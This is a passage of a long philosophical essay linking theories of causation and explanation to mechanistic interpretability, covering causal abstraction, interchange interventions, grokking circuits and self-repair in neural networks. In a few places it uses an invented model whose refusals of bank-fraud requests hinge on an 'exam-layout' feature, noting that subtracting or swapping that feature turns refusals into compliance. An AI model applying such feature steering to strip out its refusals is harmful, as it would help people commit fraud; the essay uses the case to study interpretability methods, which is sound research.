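He uses "part" to mean something like a weaker condition that a stronger one includes. Being red is part of being scarlet, since anything scarlet is red and also has a particular shade. If the target had been red but not scarlet, Sophie would still have pecked, so redness screens off scarletness, and scarletness fails (i). Being coloured is part of being red, but if the target had been coloured and not red, she would not have pecked, so redness passes (i). It also passes (ii), because it screens off each particular shade.

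This gives Yablo two answers to Kim. First, if a mental state is part of the physical state that realises it, the two don't compete, just as a target's being red and round doesn't make its redness irrelevant. Second, the mental state may be the better candidate for the cause. To the extent that someone in pain would still have winced if different neurons had realised the pain, the pain is more proportional to the wince than the brain state is. How far that is true depends on how brains work, which philosophers can't learn from the concept of pain.

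*Crimson brain, red mind* disputes the comparison with colours. Two shades of red exclude each other, since nothing is both scarlet and crimson all over, but the physical realisers of a mental state don't. If the objection is right, Yablo's first answer needs another account of how mental states relate to brain states. The pigeon example can still support his second answer, because the screening-off test depends only on what would have happened under different conditions.

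Woodward reports two other objections. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober describe a quantity Y that equals 6 when X is either 3 or 22. If a cause could include no more detail than its effect required, "X = 3 caused Y = 6" would be false, which they find implausible. Thomas Bontly suggests that proportionality is only a rule about helpful ways of talking. If so, proportionality would support the practical claim about higher-level concepts but not the explanatory one.

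Yablo also warns against making the test stricter. He imagines a rule on which a cause has to screen off every rival, including rivals that are neither parts nor wholes of it. If each of n candidates is as likely as not to screen off any other, and these chances are independent, the probability that none survives is

(1 − (1/4)^(n−1))^n

That is 56% for two candidates, 82% for three and 98% for five. So a cause can't be disqualified just because some other description also guarantees its effect, since almost nothing would then count as a cause.

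Yablo thinks the proportional cause sometimes even includes facts outside the agent. He borrows an example from Quine, who asks why a cat jumped onto a roof. The cat wanted to get onto that roof, and many different brain states would have counted as wanting this. Quine doubted that even someone who knew everything about cats could give a manageable anatomical description that covered them all. The states are alike in their relation to the roof.

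### Interventions

In 2003 James Woodward defined causation in a way that experimenters can use. Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, where an intervention is a change to X that can affect Y only through X. Turning a barometer's needle by hand doesn't bring on a storm, so the reading doesn't cause the weather, even if it predicts the weather well.

This gives interventionists a reply to the exclusion argument. If we keep Douglas quiet while the cogwheels turn, the clock still booms, so his order makes no difference to it. We can't test a decision like this, because step 1 of Kim's own argument implies that the decision can't change while the brain state stays fixed. We can only change the decision by changing the brain, and then the arm may well stay down. Steering a network works in the same way. If subtracting the exam-layout direction stops the invented model's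 refusals, and does nothing else that could stop them, the layout feature causes refusals by Woodward's standard.

In his 2021 account, Woodward distinguishes two faults in causal claims. A claim may assert a dependence that doesn't exist, as "she pecked because the target was coloured" does, or leave out dependences that do exist, as "she pecked because it was scarlet" leaves out the other reds. He treats proportionality as a matter of degree, so the scarlet claim can be true but less good than the red one. On this account, Shapiro and Sober's "X = 3 caused Y = 6" is also true, though it leaves out that X = 22 gives Y = 6 too.

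But a complete physical account includes every dependence, so by this standard it should be best. Woodward has replied that nobody has such an account, because nobody knows the exact physical state of anything or the exact laws. People who have a network's weights do have the equivalent for that network, since they can compute the result of any change. Woodward's version of proportionality therefore allows an engineer to explain a refusal by citing a feature, but doesn't require it. To require it, one has to add that a cause should include only what makes a difference to the effect.

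### When the higher-level state makes the difference

List and Menzies build that demand into their definition, which they published in 2009. The presence of a property F makes a difference to the presence of G if

(i) in every relevantly similar situation with F, G is present; and
(ii) in every relevantly similar situation without F, G is absent.

Suppose a drug cures patients at any regular dose of 150 mg or more but not at lower doses, and a patient recovers on 150 mg. "She took more than 50 mg" fails (i), because patients on 100 mg stay ill. "She took exactly 150 mg" fails (ii), because patients on 200 mg also recover. "She took at least 150 mg" passes both.

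They apply the definition to an experiment by Richard Andersen's group at Caltech, which recorded neurons in a part of the monkey brain that encodes plans to reach for things. The group's program used average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5% accuracy compared with 12.5% for guessing. Many sequences of firing produce the same average rate, so many patterns of neural activity can realise the same intention. On a particular occasion, a monkey intends to reach for a piece of fruit, pattern N₁ realises that intention, and the monkey reaches for the fruit.

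If another neural pattern, N₂, had realised the same intention and the monkey would still have reached, then N₁ fails condition (ii). The intention makes the difference and N₁ does not, even though N₁ was sufficient for the reach. List and Menzies call this downwards exclusion because the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one. Upwards exclusion occurs if N₂ is just as close a possibility but would not have led to the reach. The intention then fails condition (i), and only the neural pattern makes a difference.

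The monkey's intention and N₁ can also both make a difference. List and Menzies rank situations by their similarity to the actual one and test each condition in the most similar situations to which it applies. If the most similar situations in which the monkey has the intention all contain N₁, and replacing N₁ with anything else, including N₂, would have prevented the reach, then the intention and N₁ both pass. In such cases the exclusion principle is false, even when restricted to causes that make a difference. List and Menzies conclude that whether the principle holds depends on the system, and that nobody can establish it from the concept of causation alone.

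In the invented model, an engineer could check this by making small random changes to the activations while keeping the strength of the exam-layout pattern the same. If the model still refuses, the layout, rather than the exact activations, makes the difference. If the model stops refusing, either the pattern is too coarse to explain the refusal or the engineer has misidentified it.

The answer depends on which situations count as relevantly similar. If a pharmacy sells the drug only as a 150 mg tablet, and patients take one or none, "exactly 150 mg" passes both conditions. List and Menzies accept that similarity varies with context. Jäger, in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation* (2021), finds two problems with their conditions and proposes a version closer to Yablo's, in which higher-level properties can still be proportional causes.

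Downwards exclusion also has the odd result that a brain state can guarantee a movement without being a cause of it. *Difference-Making, Closure, and Exclusion* sets out the objection that any evidence that physical states suffice for all effects seems to be equally good evidence that physical states cause them. A defender of higher-level explanation can concede this, because the explanatory claim requires only that the intention gives information that N₁ leaves out, namely which changes to the neurons would have left the reach as it was.

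### Causal emergence

Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed a way of measuring which level has the stronger causal relations. Their theory of causal emergence, from 2013, starts with a table of probabilities T(i, j) that a system in state i will move to state j. The experimenter sets the system to each of its n states equally often and records what follows. The effective information is the average number of bits that the next state gives about the state the experimenter chose:

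EI = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_j T(i, j) log₂ [T(i, j) / q(j)], where q(j) = (1/n) Σ_i T(i, j)

Take a system with eight states. From any of the first seven, it moves at random to one of those seven, each with probability 1/7. If it is in the eighth, it stays there. Each q(j) is then 1/8. A start in any of the first seven states contributes log₂(8/7), about 0.19 bits, because the next state shows only that the start wasn't the eighth. A start in the eighth contributes log₂ 8, which is 3 bits. The average is

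EI = (7 × 0.19 + 3) / 8 ≈ 0.54 bits

We can group the first seven states into one state, A, and call the eighth B. A always leads to A and B to B, so the next state always identifies the starting state, and the effective information is 1 bit. This is about 0.46 bits more than in the lower-level description. Hoel reports a gain of 0.45 bits for a chain of eight states in *When the map is better than the territory* (2016). In this theory, a system is causally emergent when the higher level has more effective information.

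The gain can come from two places. *Emergence as the conversion of information* (2021) gives the formula

effective information = determinism − degeneracy

Determinism is high when each state has a predictable successor, and degeneracy is high when different states lead to the same successor. In the eight-state system, degeneracy is zero, and grouping raises effective information by removing the randomness among the seven states. Grouping can also raise effective information in a system without randomness. If states 1, 2 and 3 all lead to state 1, and state 4 leads to itself, the effective information is 0.81 bits. Grouping the first three states raises it to 1 bit.

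Most groupings lower the effective information. Splitting the eight states into the first four and the last four leaves about 0.01 bits. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey, gives a network of logical switches for which one grouping raises the effective information from 1.15 bits to 1.55 and another lowers it to 0.18. The measure therefore seems to provide a way to calculate when a coarser description is better and by how much, which Putnam's peg example lacked.

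The objection is that the number depends on how often the experimenter chooses each state. At the lower level, she put the system into the eighth state one time in eight. At the higher level, she put it into B, which is the same state, half the time. If she also chooses the eighth state half the time at the lower level, and each of the others one time in fourteen, the lower-level description also gives exactly 1 bit and the advantage disappears. In general, grouping states can never add information if the interventions at both levels come from the same distribution, so all of the apparent gain comes from changing the distribution.

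Researchers who use the theory make this change deliberately. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) defines the higher-level measure by spreading the interventions evenly over the grouped states, and then evenly over the original states within each group. A defender could say that the higher-level description should get the credit, because anyone who describes a system in terms of A and B will naturally intervene on A and B. But then the measure compares two ways of experimenting on the system, and doesn't show that the lower-level description misses anything about the system itself. In *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), Hoel calls the first version of the theory incomplete, partly because it relied on effective information, which he now thinks underestimates emergence.

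Despite the objection, the A and B description has one merit. From any of the seven states, the next state is certain to be in A, so one can predict whether the system will be in A or B without knowing which of the seven it was in. The split into four and four lacks this property. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) treats the property as one of two requirements for a usable grouping. The other is that a grouped state should represent the original states well enough, and A does this badly because it doesn't show which of the seven states the system is in. Whether that matters depends on what someone wants to predict.

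A language model has far too many possible activations for anyone to fill in such a table. Interpretability researchers usually instead start by proposing a particular algorithm, then test whether the network carries it out.

### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern gave a formal definition of one causal model being an abstraction of another in 2019, and Atticus Geiger and colleagues adapted it to neural networks. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, restate both versions. An algorithm here is a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones. A mapping τ translates every state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and every state of the algorithm has to correspond to at least one state of the network. A second mapping, ω, follows from τ and translates interventions, so that fixing certain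 activations corresponds to fixing a variable. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if both routes lead to the same place for every permitted intervention i:

τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i)

In the strictest version, each variable has its own set of neurons. Because features often share neurons, Geiger and colleagues relaxed this requirement. They first apply a reversible function, the alignment map, to each layer's activations, then assign each variable its own set of the resulting coordinates.

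Suppose a network takes three numbers, x, y and z, and returns their sum. A researcher thinks it first computes S = x + y and then S + z, and that she has found the activations that represent S. For the base input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the output is 6. For the source input (4, 5, 6), S is 9 and the output is 15. She runs the network on the source and records those activations, then runs it on the base and replaces the same activations with the recorded ones. Researchers call this an interchange intervention. If she is right, the network should now compute 9 + 3 and return 12, which neither input normally produces.

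If the network does return 12, she still can't be sure. Each number in the source is 3 higher than in the base, so activations that represented y + z or x + z would also have led to 12. A less regular source separates the hypotheses:

| What the swapped activations represent | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| y + z | 12 | 16 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
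| x only | 9 | 9 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 19 |
| nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these tests in which the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's prediction. If 940 of 1,000 swaps produce the predicted number, the accuracy is 94%.

In a large network, the researcher doesn't know in advance where to look for S. In a method called distributed alignment search, Geiger and colleagues train the alignment map until swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. They restrict the map to linear functions that in effect rotate the activations. A linear map can find a variable that the network stores along some direction, but it can do little computing itself.

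Causal abstraction gives a precise meaning to the claim that an intermediate-level concept S is true of a network. Although S isn't a neuron or a list of neurons, the claim that the network computes S implies predictions about thousands of experiments on the neurons, any of which could be wrong. The claim also avoids Kim's problem, because nobody has to decide whether S or the activations caused the output.

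### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if researchers allow the alignment map to be any reversible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that performs the task, on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always lead to different activations.
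- At every layer, some activations exist that would lead to each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm fit onto the network's layers in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The theorem covers the kind of intervention researchers use in practice, which inserts values that other inputs or other swaps could have produced. The proof works because the activations still contain the whole input. A powerful enough map can compute the value of the algorithm's variable from them, put it in one coordinate and store everything else in the others. After a swap, it can translate the new coordinates into activations that lead to the predicted output, because such activations always exist. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the map performed.

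The authors consider the assumptions reasonable for practical purposes but admit that some networks violate them. Theorems of this kind can also require maps that nobody could ever find, so the authors trained some maps. In one experiment, small networks received four vectors and had to report whether the first two matched if and only if the last two did. With linear maps, the accuracy for two plausible algorithms fell sharply in the third layer, which a researcher might take as evidence of where the network performs each step. With non-linear maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps also reached over 80% for one of these algorithms on untrained networks with random weights. Accuracy for a third algorithm, which only copied the first vector before computing the answer, stayed at about 50%, apparently because even these maps weren't powerful enough.

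They then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on texts that introduce two people, say that one gives something to the other, and stop before the recipient's name. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, recording whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet non-linear maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on models of every size before any training. The largest model learned the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map fitted it almost perfectly at every stage.

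A perfect score on an untrained model can't show that the model uses the algorithm, since the model can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes a network that can do the task. This makes the experiment stronger evidence against unrestricted maps than the proof is. The experiment is weaker evidence against linear maps, which came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model.

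### Many explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual criteria single out one explanation. They trained very small networks to compute logical functions, so that they could list possible explanations instead of searching for one. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, which computes "exclusive or" (XOR). XOR is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several algorithms can compute it. For example, one checks that at least one input is 1 and that not both are, while another checks separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

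Some researchers first look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour on its own, and then interpret the neurons in it. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit in a network by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical operations consistent with their activations. The 85 circuits had 45,543 such interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

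Other researchers propose an algorithm first and search for it with interchange interventions. Méloux and colleagues tried this with only two algorithms for XOR and found that both could be mapped onto the neurons with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy. There were 159 such mappings in total, counting only those that were minimal by their definition. Most of the explanations from the two searches conflict, since they attribute different algorithms to the network or place the same algorithm in different neurons.

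As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, 3,209 valid circuits were found in the last few layers alone, so the whole network has at least that many if its earlier layers contain any.

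Ambiguity arises easily in these tasks. A network with two binary inputs has only four possible input combinations, apart from added noise, and so only sixteen pairs of base and source. Very different algorithms can agree on sixteen tests, just as three hypotheses about the sum agreed on 12. When the authors trained networks on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions, which suggests that richer behaviour leaves room for fewer rival explanations. But they are right that anyone who expects the ambiguity to disappear in language models has to show it, particularly since researchers can't list the alternative explanations there.

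### Restricting the tests

One response to Sutter and colleagues is to permit only linear maps. In their experiments on Pythia, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own ability to do the task. They admit that this inclines them to trust linear maps but that they can't formally justify doing so. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so these maps too may learn part of the task. Some networks also appear to store information in other ways. Researchers have found, for instance, days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers along a helix. A linear test could therefore miss an algorithm that the network uses, so Sutter and colleagues advise choosing the restriction case by case.

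Requiring the map to generalise is more promising, because the proof gives no reason to expect a map fitted to some inputs to work on others. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on texts with one set of names and tested it on texts with different names, its accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than their order. The test inputs have to differ from the training inputs in some respect that is irrelevant to the algorithm. New examples alone are not enough, since the maps in the main experiments did well on new test examples.

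Researchers can also count the map as part of the explanation. If a one-variable algorithm fits an untrained model only with the help of an eight-layer map, the explanation as a whole is not simple. Researchers who train probes had a similar argument years earlier, because a complicated probe can learn to compute a property that the network never uses. Their remedies included checking how much a probe could memorise and measuring its accuracy against its complexity.

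In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call an explanation explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it gives at each layer are close to the network's own, and they argue that there is one ideal explanation for it to match. Requiring this faithfulness would rule out a circuit that gives the right answers by a different route. But comparing a variable such as S with a list of activations requires a mapping between them, and the choice of mapping was the problem. A copy of the network would also match perfectly, so closeness can't be the only standard. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also connect understanding with compression, the ability to reproduce many observations from a short description. A short algorithm with a short mapping that still predicts the activations would satisfy the demands for both faithfulness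 and compression.

Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, or to pass several kinds of test. They also consider whether uniqueness matters. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of mechanics, which assume different basic entities but make the same predictions. Similarly, an engineer who only wants to stop the invented model from writing fraudulent emails could accept either of two explanations if both correctly predict the effect of every change she might make. But she couldn't accept both as accounts of which algorithm the model runs, and they might disagree about a change she hasn't tried.

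If the map is flexible enough, a researcher could find an exam-layout variable in a model that never detects layout, much as someone free to attribute any beliefs could fit them to any behaviour. To guard against this, she could find the variable with a simple map on requests for help with bank fraud, then apply the same map unchanged to requests about weapons or medicine. She could also run the same search on an untrained copy of the model. If swapping the variable still turned refusals into compliance on the new subjects, and the search failed on the untrained copy, she would have good evidence that the concept of exam layout describes something in the model and not just in her map.

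## Explaining networks from their neurons and circuits, 2017 to 2025

Some researchers start with a network's neurons and weights and try to find out which concepts fit them, rather than starting with a concept to test, such as an exam-layout variable. Their results are evidence about how much a component-level account can explain by itself.

### A chip with nothing hidden

Neuroscientists often blame a lack of data for how little they understand about the brain. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscientists' methods on a system for which they had all the data, the MOS 6502 processor. This chip ran the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. A simulation based on their work could run Donkey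 Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second on the state of every transistor and wire.

Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording similarly removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each game. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games, because each helps to perform a simple function, such as addition, that one game needed and another didn't. No transistor on the chip specialises in a game, but a neuroscientist might have mistaken some of these for "Donkey Kong transistors".

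Other methods were misleading too. Some transistors switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. A statistical method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns and identified the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. Both are real parts of the design, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information.

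Jonas and Kording knew what a good explanation of a processor would look like because electrical engineering students learn one. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers (small stores) and saving the result. This explanation includes registers and adders but mostly leaves out individual transistors.

The simulation could predict every voltage on the chip, yet none of these methods led to the textbook explanation. That supports the practical claim that people need intermediate-level concepts, though other methods might have done better. Jonas and Kording simulated only the start of three games, and they thought removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. They also thought the right structure would be fairly easy to test if someone could guess it.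 The study is weaker evidence for the explanatory claim, because Jonas and Kording took the engineers' explanation as their standard and didn't argue that it was better than a complete transistor-level account.

### The circuits programme

Three years later, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI reported more success with an artificial network. For *Zoom In*, they spent thousands of hours studying single neurons, mostly in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They compared their work to the invention of the microscope and made three claims, which they described as deliberately speculative. The first was that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions in the activations, or weighted combinations of neurons. The second was that weights connect features into circuits that researchers can understand. The third, which they called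 universality, was that similar features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

Their main example was a family of neurons that detect curves. Each neuron responds to a curve at a particular angle, and when the researchers rotated an image, one neuron gradually stopped responding as the next one started. In the trained weights, a curve detector has strong positive connections from simpler line and curve detectors, arranged along the shape of the curve. The group then set the weights of a new circuit by hand, working only from their explanation and without copying the trained weights, and it behaved much like the original. This passes Marr's test of programming an ability.

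Olah and colleagues examined neurons and weights, but all three of their claims are about features and circuits. They also found neurons that didn't fit any single concept, such as one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They called such neurons polysemantic and considered them a major obstacle. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections between features.

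### Adding on a clock

The most complete explanation of this kind concerns a much smaller network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit. Here the limit was 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those answers but failed on new pairs until, after about 10,000 passes through the data, it suddenly began to get nearly all of them right. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

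The network added numbers by rotation. On a 12-hour clock, for example, each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. Adding these angles gives 450 degrees, a full turn plus 90, so the answer is 3. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this method, in which sums wrap around automatically, with a slide rule, on which a person adds two lengths along a line.

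A network has no angles to add, only activations. It represents each number a by the cosine and sine of its angle, and combines two numbers with the identities

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B
sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 7 and 8, the cosines are −0.87 and −0.5, and the sines are −0.5 and −0.87. The first identity gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, which are the cosine and sine of 90 degrees. The network then gives each answer c a score that depends on the cosine of the angle between c and the sum. For the correct answer, that angle is zero and the cosine is 1, its highest value.

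With one circle, some wrong answers score too close to the right one. On the 12-hour clock, 2 and 4 score 0.87 when the answer is 3, and with 113 numbers the nearest wrong answers score 0.998. The network therefore uses several circles on which the numbers are in different orders. If we add a second clock on which each hour moves the hand 150 degrees, the right answer scores 1 + 1 = 2, its neighbours score 0.87 − 0.87 = 0, and the best wrong answers score 1.

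Nanda and colleagues found this in the weights. The network's embedding matrix is a table that turns each input number into a list of 128 values. The researchers followed those values as the input went from 0 to 112 and used a Fourier transform to split them into waves. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six had a significant size, and later parts of the network used five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Each frequency places the input numbers around a circle. At frequency 14, each number is about 45 degrees further round than the one before. Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 fitted a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

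The researchers could then write down an approximate formula for the network's scores:

score(c) ≈ Σ_k α_k cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42, 52

Only the formula's five coefficients α_k were fitted to the network, yet the formula accounts for 95% of the variation in more than 1.4 million scores. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, while removing all other frequencies improved it slightly. The formula's scores also led to smaller errors than the network's own.

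Nanda and colleagues explain the network by an algorithm they call Fourier multiplication. The network has more than 200,000 weights, but someone who knows only that it adds angles on five circles can predict which changes will ruin its answers and which won't. The researchers got all of this from the weights, as an opponent of the explanatory claim can point out, but they got it by looking for waves and rotations, and their explanation is stated in those terms.

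The algorithm also explained the sudden success on new pairs. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would have done at earlier points in training with only the five frequencies, and how well without them. The circles began to form after about 1,400 passes and were mostly in place by 9,400, while accuracy on new pairs was still low. The network then lost its memorised answers, and accuracy on new pairs jumped. Someone who recorded only the network's answers would have seen no change for 8,000 passes. The weights contained evidence of the change, but finding it required knowing which frequencies to look at. The researchers knew this only after studying the finished network, and they say their method can't predict when such a jump will occur.

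### Multiplication in the wrong terms

For several years, networks that had learned modular multiplication seemed much harder to explain. Researchers applied the same Fourier transform and found that these networks used nearly every frequency, which suggested a different and messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this apparent messiness to the use of a transform suited to addition. With the corresponding transform for multiplication, only a few frequencies remain and the neurons fall into clear groups.

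The network turns multiplication into addition by using discrete logarithms. With a limit of 7, for instance, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3:

| Power of 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder after dividing by 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Modulo 7, the fourth power of 3 is 4 and the fifth power is 5. To multiply 4 by 5, we add these exponents on a clock with six hours. That gives 9, which wraps round to 3, and the third power of 3 is 6 modulo 7. This is correct, since 20 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7.

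Researchers had complete access to such networks before anyone found this explanation, so they needed a different mathematical concept, not more data. The transform for multiplication comes from number theory, and mathematicians defined it without looking at any network, so it can't have absorbed the network's computation. Sutter and colleagues showed that flexible alignment maps can find a simple pattern in anything, but those maps learned from the networks they were meant to explain.

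### One sum, several algorithms

Kim worried that findings about one realiser of pain may not apply to another, and a similar worry arises for networks that do modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many networks to add modulo 59 and found that some used the rotation algorithm (the "Clock") while others used a different one (the "Pizza").

A Pizza network also puts the numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between the two inputs instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 7 and 8, which add up to 3, is towards half past seven. The midpoint of 5 and 10, which also add up to 3, is in the same direction but closer to the centre. The midpoint of 1 and 2 is on the opposite side, towards half past one. All pairs that add up to 3 have their midpoints on this line through the centre, and every other answer has its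 own line. The network finds the line closest to the midpoint, which is like finding the right pair of opposite pizza slices.

This method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. In general, the Pizza's score for an answer is the Clock's score multiplied by |cos(D/2)|, where D is the angle between the inputs. This factor is 0.97 for 7 and 8 but 0.26 for 5 and 10. In one network, which gives equal attention to both inputs, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores from each circle, while the Clock formula explained about 75%.

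Both networks got every sum right, so their answers didn't show which algorithm they used. When the researchers kept only one circle of each embedding, the Pizza network failed completely for certain distances between the inputs, while the Clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the distance. As Kim would have predicted, two networks that both added perfectly didn't respond to damage in the same way.

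Which algorithm a network learns depends on its design. The Clock has to multiply the inputs, which attention makes easy, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons can compute. Strong attention therefore favours the Clock, and wider layers favour the Pizza. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, met the paper's strict standard for arranging the numbers in circles. Others arranged them along lines or complicated curves, which the paper left for later work.

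Whether these count as different algorithms depends partly on how much detail the description includes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the apparently different solutions carry out a single, more abstract algorithm related to the Chinese remainder theorem. According to this theorem, several partial clues can together identify a number. For example, if an hour on a 12-hour clock is divisible by 3 and leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, it must be 3 o'clock. Each group of neurons in these networks provides a rougher clue of this kind, and the network combines them. Comparing many networks requires a general description like this one, which covers both the Clock and the Pizza. But it leaves out that a Pizza circle fails on opposite numbers, and anyone who wants to know how a particular network will break needs that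 kind of detail.

The evidence for the circuits programme's third claim, universality, is mixed in the same way. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) found that networks that learned a wider class of mathematical operations all drew on one family of solutions, but which members of the family they used varied from network to network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found waves and trigonometric identities in a model that adds numbers shown as images. Different kinds of network therefore sometimes reach similar solutions, but a researcher has to check each network.

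### Self-repair

A single network can also produce the same output in more than one way. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how a 7-billion-parameter language model recalls facts. For example, the model should complete "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" with "baseball". Each layer adds something to the final score for that word, so the researchers could calculate a layer's direct contribution. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on unrelated prompts and measured how much the final score changed.

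Removing a layer usually lowered the score by less than the layer's direct contribution, even though later layers also depend on its output. In one example, when the researchers removed the attention heads in layer 18, those in layer 20 contributed more. Neurons in late layers, which normally lower the score of the model's top-scoring word, also lowered it less after the removal. These effects were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the loss. If a layer there normally adds 2 to the score for "baseball", removing it lowers the final score by only about 0.6.

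The model had not been trained with parts of the network switched off, a method that can make a network robust to damage. The authors conjecture that training may sometimes break components by accident, which would make backups useful. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the effect in several families of models when researchers removed single attention heads, although the amount of repair varied greatly from prompt to prompt.

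Self-repair makes it harder to tell what a component does. A researcher who removes a layer and sees little change may conclude that the layer was unimportant, even if it supplied most of the score in the undamaged model. On List and Menzies's definition, a layer doesn't make the difference to an answer if the model would have given the same answer without it, even if the model used that layer to produce the answer. To explain why the answer stays the same when the layer is removed, we have to say what the layer and its backup have in common, for example, that both raise the score for the athlete's sport.

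Networks' activations can also vary widely while their behaviour stays the same. Some AI safety researchers conclude from findings like these that neural computations are multiply realisable. They think this limits what they call the causal-mechanistic approach, which assumes that we can break an AI system into causal components and use them to explain precisely what it does. They argue that if a behaviour can survive the loss of the components that normally produce it, neither explanations nor safety measures should rely on those components. They expect the problem to get worse as networks grow.

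The argument succeeds against explanations that tie a behaviour to a fixed list of parts. In the invented model, for example, removing the forty attention heads that detect exam layout might allow others to take over. But researchers discovered self-repair through causal-mechanistic methods. They removed components and measured the effects, which showed both that a backup existed and where it was. Zhong and colleagues used similar causal interventions to distinguish the Pizza from the Clock. McGrath and colleagues note that self-repair is incomplete, so removing components still gives useful information.

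The experiments on modular addition and factual recall show that researchers often need a description general enough to cover several mechanisms. This is a reason to use intermediate-level concepts rather than to give up studying components. The approach would be limited if there were too many mechanisms for anyone to find or describe together, but the experiments don't show this. It is harder to say what the different mechanisms have in common for a behaviour such as deception than for addition.

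### From neurons to features

Polysemantic neurons led researchers to look for a better unit than the neuron. The leading explanation for these neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that overlap slightly. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes these directions as nearly at right angles to each other. A network with thousands of neurons can have a very large number of such directions.

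Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) with very small networks. One network stored five features in two dimensions by pointing them at the corners of a pentagon, 72 degrees apart. To read off a feature, the network measures how far the activations extend in that feature's direction. If only the first feature is present, with a strength of 1, the two neighbouring features read 0.31 and the other two are negative. The network can set readings this low to zero with little loss of accuracy.

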